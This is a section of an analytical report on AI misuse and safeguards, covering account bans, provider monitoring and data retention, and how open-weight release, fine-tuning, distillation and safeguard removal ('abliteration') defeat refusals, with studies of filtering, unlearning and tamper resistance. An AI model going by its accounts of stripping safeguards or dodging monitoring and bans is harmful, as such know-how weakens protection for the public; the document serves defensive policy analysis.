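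OpenAI has also seen banned groups return. Its report *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes new activity by a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

Country blocks have not kept Russian influence operations out. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced in August that the company had banned another cluster of Russian accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) covers another Russian operation, which OpenAI disclosed in October. Its operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and ran a sham research centre in Latin America.

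A ban still slows a group down and may make it start again with worse access. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI both banned accounts and blocked new registrations when it disrupted a scam operation in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud. Blocking registrations at least makes it harder for the scammers to sign up again right away.

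Sharing findings with other companies can do more than the ban itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some groups use different AI models for different stages of their work. Anthropic shared what it knew about the dating apps with other AI companies whose models the studio used, and with Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps. Removing an app from a store can protect users even if the studio finds another model to run it. Sharing only works if the other companies act, and Anthropic can't force them to.

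### What 832 banned accounts have in common

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, so they show what can happen but not what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations. The team also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or possible consequences.

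Most users wanted help with preparation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 used AI for tasks such as writing malicious software. Only 54 used it for "lateral movement", or going from one computer to another inside a network they had already broken into. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

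Technique counts and user skill turned out to be weak warning signs. The least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the count is a poor guide to a user's skill. The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage in autumn 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its attack stood out because the group had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another with little human direction. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is now developing detection for that kind of behaviour. Monitoring only for skilled users would also have missed the criminal with basic coding skills whom Anthropic caught selling AI-generated ransomware (Anthropic, 2025).

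The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, and the shift towards work inside networks fits that explanation. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample favours people who told Claude a lot about what they were doing. Part of the risk score comes from Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so changes to the classifiers could affect the scores even if attackers behaved as before.

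The same problem affects the figure of 54 accounts. Perhaps few attackers use AI to move through networks, or perhaps those who do are better at hiding it or run models on their own computers, where Anthropic cannot see them.

### Why a count of bans measures so little

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. This shows that OpenAI has been enforcing its rules, but nobody knows how many networks it missed, so we can't tell what share it caught.

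Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because bans can rise whether misuse is growing or shrinking. If a company bans 500 accounts one year and 1,000 the next, misuse may have doubled from 10,000 accounts to 20,000, with the company catching 5% in both years. Misuse may also have stayed at 10,000 accounts while the share caught rose to 10%, or it could have halved to 5,000 while the share caught rose to 20%.

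A company could roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding it, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose automated flags identify 200 accounts and outside researchers report 50, including 10 that the flags had already found. This suggests that the flags catch about a fifth of misuse and that there are about 1,000 such accounts in total. But people careful enough to avoid the flags are probably also better at avoiding researchers, so the true total would be higher.

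Bans do not show how much harm was prevented. Anthropic closed down a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles had attracted little visible interest. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a real audience. That may be true, but most of the influence operations in its report had drawn little or no genuine engagement, so the sites might have failed anyway.

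Companies also see only the part of an operation that passes through their service. In the Russian case that OpenAI disclosed in October, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI mostly did not see them use its models to make campaign material. The ban took away their tool for writing reports, but it may have disrupted the campaign itself much less. The operators may also have exaggerated in those reports, since they had an obvious reason to tell a superior that the campaign was going well.

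Evidence from victims can fill some of these gaps. According to Financial Express, an earlier edition of Google's report, published in September, draws on investigations of break-ins by Google's security firm Mandiant, as well as on misuse of Gemini and activity in criminal communities. An investigator who starts from a hacked network may find an AI tool that no model provider had flagged. Mandiant's investigations still leave out victims who never notice the attack or never call the firm.

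A lack of detected misuse can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. Anthropic found misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in only one of the September cases, which involved distillation, and credits their stronger cyber safeguards for the lack of malicious hacking. Those safeguards probably helped, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and the weaker models were often good enough for the attackers' purposes.

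### Monitoring and privacy

The September report also shows how much a provider can learn about its users. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as undergraduates, and knew their field of study, one student's earlier internship and the company where that student was interviewing for a job. Few people will mind that it investigated hackers, but the stored conversations that make this possible also contain honest users' medical questions, legal problems and business plans.

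The 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5 applied even to business customers who previously had zero data retention. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it also covers Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. After 30 days, Anthropic automatically deletes the data, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

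Storing requests for thirty days is long enough to catch someone who makes hundreds of attempts in a week, but much less useful against a patient user. Two requests made six weeks apart would not be in storage at the same time unless something had flagged the first. Many of the Yemeni group's sessions would also have looked innocent on their own.

According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, customers can also still use Claude models released before Fable 5 without retention. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The retention rule therefore covers the models that could do the most harm, but few of the models that Anthropic has caught people misusing. Focusing on the most dangerous models is reasonable if the main fear is a rare catastrophe, but it is a poor way to reduce everyday crime.

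Many regulated businesses said they could not use a model on these terms. In September, Anthropic responded with a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers, including large banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The news site The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

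This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its API key, and its security team can tell better than Anthropic whether strange traffic comes from a thief or a new project. It works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the warning goes to the culprit. Resellers fall in between. In the chikungunya case, researchers kept using Claude after the ban through partners with zero data retention. Those partners may not have known, but a partner that earns money from the traffic has a reason not to investigate. The plan therefore depends on Anthropic choosing carefully which customers qualify.

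Anthropic's announcement did not explain how it would connect warnings from different customers. If each company investigates only its own data, an attacker who rotates keys stolen from ten companies might look like a small anomaly at each, and none may see the whole campaign. The hacktivist worked undisturbed for a month, which suggests that the problem is real.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Real-time filters can still block their requests, but Anthropic doesn't store their conversations, so it can't search them for a project spread over several weeks.

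## When does publishing the weights remove the controls?

People who download an open-weight model run it on their own computers or on ones they rent, so the developer never sees their requests and cannot filter them. Anthropic's real-time filters, by contrast, still process every request from a customer with zero data retention.

Publishing the weights removes the developer's controls for everyone who runs a copy elsewhere. The developer's hosted version can still have all the usual controls. How much protection is lost therefore depends on who would bother to run their own copy and what the model could do for them.

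### Control by control

A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The developer can require identification before download, but a user who provides it can then give the files to anyone. Once people run the model themselves, the developer can't ban their accounts or search their conversations. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can release a corrected version, but the old files will still work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

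People want open weights because the provider loses some of its control over the model. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it.

A licence still applies after a model's weights are published, because it is a legal document rather than software. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article about its successor, GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software for almost any purpose. Other developers set more conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits using them for weapons and other crimes. Meta could enforce those terms against a company that builds a public product on Llama. But it can't see what someone does with Llama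 on a laptop at home, and a person planning an attack has little reason to fear a claim for breach of contract.

| Control | For someone who runs their own copy | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Optional | Other companies that host the model can add their own |
| Identity checks | End with the first download | Download sites can ask for identification |
| Logs and monitoring | Nothing reaches the developer | Police can examine a seized computer |
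| Bans | No effect on the copy | The user loses the hosted version |
| Updates and recall | Old copies keep working | Some users switch to a better version |
| Licence terms | Still apply, but breaches are hard to see | Legal action against visible businesses |
| Refusal training | Works until someone tampers with it | Some protection against casual misuse |
| Gaps left by data filtering | Last until someone teaches the model the missing material | Protection that may last longer than refusals |

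In the earlier probability model, a patient attacker eventually beats even a robust AI model unless someone bans them. Once the weights are published, nobody can ban an attacker who runs the model on a private computer. Attackers can also tamper with the weights, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed, so they succeed sooner.

### How well refusals survive tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters (weights). Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to be harder to misuse.

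The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. From each search, the team kept the highest score among the settings that lowered the model's result on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

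Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

The tampered models in the main results kept at least nine-tenths of their score on the general test. This limit makes the compliance scores more meaningful, because tampering can also ruin a model. Without the limit, the most compliant version of one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. A model in that state may comply with every request, but its answers are of little use.

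Models this small probably know too little to help much with a serious weapon, and their answers can be convincing but wrong, so the study is better evidence about refusals than about uplift. In early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, tampering produced scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not study protections that keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

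Tampering can also be quick. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, republished by The Irish Times, the Financial Times reports that it removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Google told the newspaper that all open models face this problem.

### Models with few refusals to remove

Some open-weight models hardly refuse in the first place. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. Safeguards also barely interfered when AISI tested the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not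 often enough to hinder the tests.

Honest researchers ask dual-use questions too, so it may still be reasonable for a model to answer them all if something else guards against misuse. OpenAI, for example, had filters and monitoring to make up for GPT-5.6 Sol's unreliable refusals. Z.ai could put similar filters around the GLM-5.2 it hosts, but not around the copies that other people have downloaded.

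A broader test appeared in October. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation, asked 134 leading models 627 questions that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. Eighty-one models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed, which matches the 81 that gave a complete answer.

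These totals make the models look worse than the per-request rates do. When the user claimed to be a terrorist, the models gave a usable response just under 2% of the time. But over 627 requests, even a model that refuses nearly all of them has many chances to fail.

When the user claimed to be a safety researcher, the rate rose to 16.9%. A model's host can check such a claim, as trusted-access programmes do, but nobody checks it when the model runs on a private computer.

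Tech Against Terrorism also tested 13 models with their safeguards removed, and all 13 failed. If only a complete answer counted as a failure, these models did worse than the 134 models overall, about 60% of which failed by that standard, and 13 failures out of 13 would be very unlikely by chance. If useful advice also counted, the result is little evidence of a difference, since 132 of the 134 gave at least that much. The organisation said people could strip the safety measures from leading models within three days.

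### Counting the altered copies

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosts thousands of models without their original safeguards. Two studies searched the site for them: *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), on their use in cybercrime, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026). Two news reports give counts based on how the site lists or labels its models: *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

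| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to March 2025 | Altered models among more than 700,000 on the site | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | All related entries, including copies and training data | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | Spring 2026 | Models altered by one common method | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
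| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with labels advertising that safeguards are missing | Over 6,500 |

The totals differ partly because the studies may not all count compressed copies as new models, but the trend is clearer. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when removing safeguards became much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards.

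Download counts are harder to interpret. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise that average, including one with more than 2.5 million downloads, and one person or automated system may download the same model many times. The Irish Times reports 13 million downloads for a different group of more than 3,500 altered models, but that figure comes from the developer of the software used to make them.

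The number of downloads also doesn't show what people do with the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around altered models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and the largest group overall was general chatbots. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks as legitimate uses. Its evidence of harmful use is anecdotal. For example, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. Better evidence would be hard to collect because these models run where no provider can see them.

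### How capable is the model?

Publishing the weights of a model with limited abilities gives up little protection, but the loss grows as open-weight models approach the abilities that led companies to restrict their hosted models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six or seven months before.

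A gap of a few months can matter a lot when abilities change quickly. In July, American and British government testers tried another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks that involved attacking flawed software. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 came out in August. Stokel-Walker reports that it produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it on known flaws in web browsers. In a separate test, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request.

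Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. This was a short version of Project Glasswing with a fixed end date. Serious flaws found through Glasswing took two weeks to fix on average, so defenders who found a flaw on the first day might just have had time to fix it. Z.ai could not extend the delay once the weights were public.

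### What hardware does it need?

A model's size limits who can run it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 377 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs about 4 gigabytes. This probably helps explain why 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found were models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

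The need for powerful hardware protects the public only until someone who has it offers the model as a service. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a start-up sells access to GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, through a web browser or an API. The company says defenders need such models to imitate attackers. It offers customers a configurable moderation layer, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article appeared.

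The price of running an open model is unlikely to deter anyone. AISI let models make long attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### Do most people use a hosted copy?

Most users of a large open-weight model may never download it, because a hosted version is easier to use. The controls on that version can still stop people who act on impulse or lack technical skill.

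How many people a host's controls stop depends on what those people do after a refusal, and the most determined are also the most likely to switch to an altered copy of the model. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model. Ninety-five try the hosted version, where filters block 90% of them, and five run an altered copy. If everyone who is blocked gives up, about 15 of the 100 get help. If half of those blocked switch to an altered copy, about 57 do. These numbers are invented, but they show why a host's low rate of harmful answers is a poor measure of an open-weight model's total effect.

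Other companies can host the model, and each decides whether to filter. A host that filters carefully can restore much of the protection for its own customers, but people who want to misuse the model can choose a host that doesn't.

### Do download sites remove altered versions?

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the site has to judge which models break the rule. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 by the same maker still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions, along with other models marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated the two versions differently. In the earlier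 study of cybercrime, the site had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models, and it did not necessarily remove those it flagged.

Taking down a model achieves less once other people have copied it. The original models in the 10a Labs study had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, often under other accounts and sometimes on other sites. 10a Labs concludes that taking down the original leaves the model available.

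Its own figures suggest that takedowns could do more than this if they targeted the copies. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies on Hugging Face. One of them, with 936 copies, had disappeared from the site by the time 10a Labs published its report. Other people could replace these accounts, but perhaps not immediately.

Convenience also seems to matter a great deal. The number of new applications using altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The increase began months before the surge in altered models, around the time a popular download service made them easy to install. If easy access attracts users, making access harder should deter some of them. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said this differs from offering the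 results to everyone. Tech Against Terrorism wants sites to exclude from search results any altered models that fail an independent test, and to require verified identity for access.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Hosted fine-tuning puts the built-in safeguards at risk but leaves the outside controls in place, because the altered variant stays on the company's servers.

These controls are necessary because checks on the training data are unreliable. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmful training data passed checks by companies that offer fine-tuning. Harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In their own tests, an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Companies should therefore test the fine-tuned model even when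 the customer's data looks harmless.

The same accident can happen to a downloaded model, and nobody outside the organisation using it is there to notice. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* points out that public organisations such as hospitals adapt open-weight models for their own use. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may unintentionally weaken the refusals, and it will have no filter to back them up unless it installs one.

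### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the same controls as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The main difference is how many people get a copy. A state agency that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so everyone else would still use the hosted version with its controls. But the agency could remove the model's refusals, and the developer might never find out.

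If a thief publishes the weights, the model becomes an open release that the developer did not prepare for. The Stable Diffusion leak was a mild case because Stability AI planned to publish the weights anyway. A leak would be much worse for a model whose developer had counted on filters to make up for weak refusals. Companies that rely more on deployment controls therefore have a greater need to keep their weights secure.

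### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation can spread a model's abilities even if nobody copies its weights. Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese AI developers since February 2026, beyond those it had already disclosed. It attributes the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. At its peak, this campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen.

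Qwen is also one of the most popular starting points for altered models. 10a Labs found that Chinese-origin models accounted for 38% of altered entries on Hugging Face, and that Qwen made up 80% of those whose model family it could identify. Abilities that Anthropic offers only behind filters and account checks could therefore reach people without either control.

According to Anthropic's own research, distilling a leading model can help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't transfer with those abilities, so the new model refuses only what its own developer trains it to refuse. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Qwen improved or how much of that improvement Alibaba could have achieved by itself.

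The campaign by Z.ai, which Anthropic calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu, was smaller but more closely linked to misuse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. It started with Fable 5 but gave up on that model after Anthropic's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If Anthropic is right, weak safeguards on those hosted models helped produce an open-weight model that nobody can now withdraw.

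## Can safeguards be made to survive open release?

Tampering removes refusals so easily because refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in the weights. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous laboratory method may still contain the explanation, and a little further training brings it out. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a case in which ten harmful examples were enough. If a model never learned the method, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable texts, computing time and a way to check that the training worked.

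Developers have tried to make attacks harder by filtering the training data, removing knowledge from a finished model, or training the model so that tampering works less well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough further training on enough data will undo any of these protections. The realistic goal is to make tampering require more resources.

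### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training language models from scratch, with and without material on dual-use biology. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

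To build the filter, the team used another language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained two or more of those terms. This removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. A more selective version sent the documents removed from the final stage to a classifier, which allowed about half of them back in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

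The team then measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves, and the test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no loss outside biology.

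Next, the team tampered with the models by training them on the kind of biology papers that the filter had kept out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best protections added after training could withstand. One attack on the models' internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test, but not on the harder version.

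Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the dangerous knowledge either. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident, although it might still weaken the model's refusals.

In absolute terms, the attack needed little computing power. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can run thousands. Finding the right texts may be harder. The biology papers and tests came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, though nobody yet knows how good an attacker's texts have to be.

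Retraining also has to be done only once. If a skilled team retrains a filtered model and publishes the result, filtering no longer protects against novices, because they can download it for free, as people already do with models whose refusals have been removed.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. An attacker could likewise supply text from a textbook or connect the model to a search engine.

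O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in this situation, because anyone with a search engine can look things up without it. This is a fair point about their own models, which were weak even for their size, but it is less reassuring about a model that can read twenty papers, find where they conflict and work out why an experiment failed. As models get better at reasoning, keeping facts out of their memory provides less protection.

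Besides keeping the models ignorant, the team tried teaching them false biology. This failed, and often raised their scores on the weapons-related test. The invented documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Newer work on filtering

Removing whole documents discards useful text, since a news story about farming may contain a single sentence about a pathogen. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a harmless stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

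After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could tell familiar material from unfamiliar.

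The trend with size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. In their tests, restoring the missing knowledge also took a smaller share of the original training effort as models grew.

Filtering a model's training data can fail entirely if the filter is too mild. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, after filtering out some hazardous biology and roughly halving the text from several other biology sources. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved. Once both models had lost their refusals, they did about equally well on biology. This is unsurprising, since a student who reads half as many biology books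 still learns a lot of biology. This result and *Deep Ignorance* together suggest that a developer has to remove nearly everything on a subject to keep a model from learning it.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Much dangerous biology consists of such facts. For example, a model can't easily work out from general knowledge how a particular virus behaves in a particular animal, because that information comes from experiments that someone ran and wrote up.

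Filtering training data does not work well against general tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests, which do not depend on rare facts. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data.

Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. To find a flaw, an attacker reads code, predicts how it will handle unexpected input and writes a small program to check. A programmer does the same when fixing a bug. Filtering the training data could remove articles about known attacks, but a model that understands software well could rediscover many of those attacks. Removing the underlying skill would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its most valuable users. Casper and colleagues say it is an unsolved question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

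The texts an attacker needs are also easier to find for hacking than for dangerous pathogens. OpenAI took many of its hacking exercises for gpt-oss from public competitions, whereas assembling a good collection of papers on dangerous pathogens takes experts. Even if a company managed to filter out hacking skills, an attacker could put them back fairly easily.

Some companies are trying anyway. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) mentions that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. The important test for an open-weight model is whether those abilities stay low after someone trains it on hacking exercises.

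Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data also takes away help that vaccine researchers need. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. The developer would not need to train two models from scratch, since adding the missing material later is fairly cheap for a company that has it. The same arrangement could work for open weights, with the filtered version free to download and the full one available only on the developer's servers.

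### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to filter training data before an expensive training run, and they may discover a mistake only after the run ends. Unlearning instead starts from a finished model. In one common approach, the developer trains the model so that its internal activations are scrambled when it processes text on the forbidden subject, while its handling of other text stays the same.

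Before any tampering, scrambling a model's activations works about as well as filtering. It also helps where filtering fails. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the models with scrambled activations still struggled to answer. Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection. But further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the scrambling, and no combination withstood an attacker who both tampered with the model and supplied the missing information.

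Rathi and Radford compared how much medical text it took to restore a model's medical knowledge. A model with token filtering needed 13 times as much as one that had gone through unlearning. A model with ordinary document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage in Deep Ignorance. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so the tenfold advantage is not a general rule.

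### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also simulate the attack during training. It tampers with a copy of the model, sees how the weights change, and adjusts the original so that the same change does less damage. But realistic attacks take many steps, and simulating a new one for every adjustment requires too much computation.

Progress has been slow. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper estimated that the best protections added after training survive a few dozen steps of tampering, or perhaps a couple of hundred. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes attackers undoing such protections within minutes.

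A method called PATCHER, published in June 2026, reduces the computation needed by reusing each simulated attack for many adjustments. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that it cut the success rate of attacks by 53 to 68% on three tests, compared with the next best method. These figures come from whichever of three sets of harmful examples was most favourable to PATCHER. On one of the tests, a model trained with PATCHER and then tampered with complied with 18%, 37% or 71% of harmful requests, depending on which set the attacker used. With ordinary safety training, the figures were 56%, 70% and 76%. PATCHER therefore helped a lot against the first set but hardly at all against the third, and a real attacker can try all three and keep the best result.

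An older method designed to resist tampering did worse than ordinary safety training, with over 90% compliance each time. The main tests used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. PATCHER is an improvement, but no developer could rely on it to protect a model with dangerous abilities. Its results are also hard to compare with those of other defences because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, studies of tamper resistance use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

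### Trying to build the worst version first

Attackers can strip out a model's refusals, so a developer learns little about the risk by testing the version it plans to publish. Before release, the developer can instead modify the model as an attacker would, build the most dangerous version it can, and measure what that version can do. The UK AI Security Institute ranks such testing, along with filtering, among the most important measures for open-weight models.

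OpenAI did this for the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it for biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and for hacking, using the competition exercises.

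OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both biology and hacking. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests, but did worse on the others and in hacking. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach "High".

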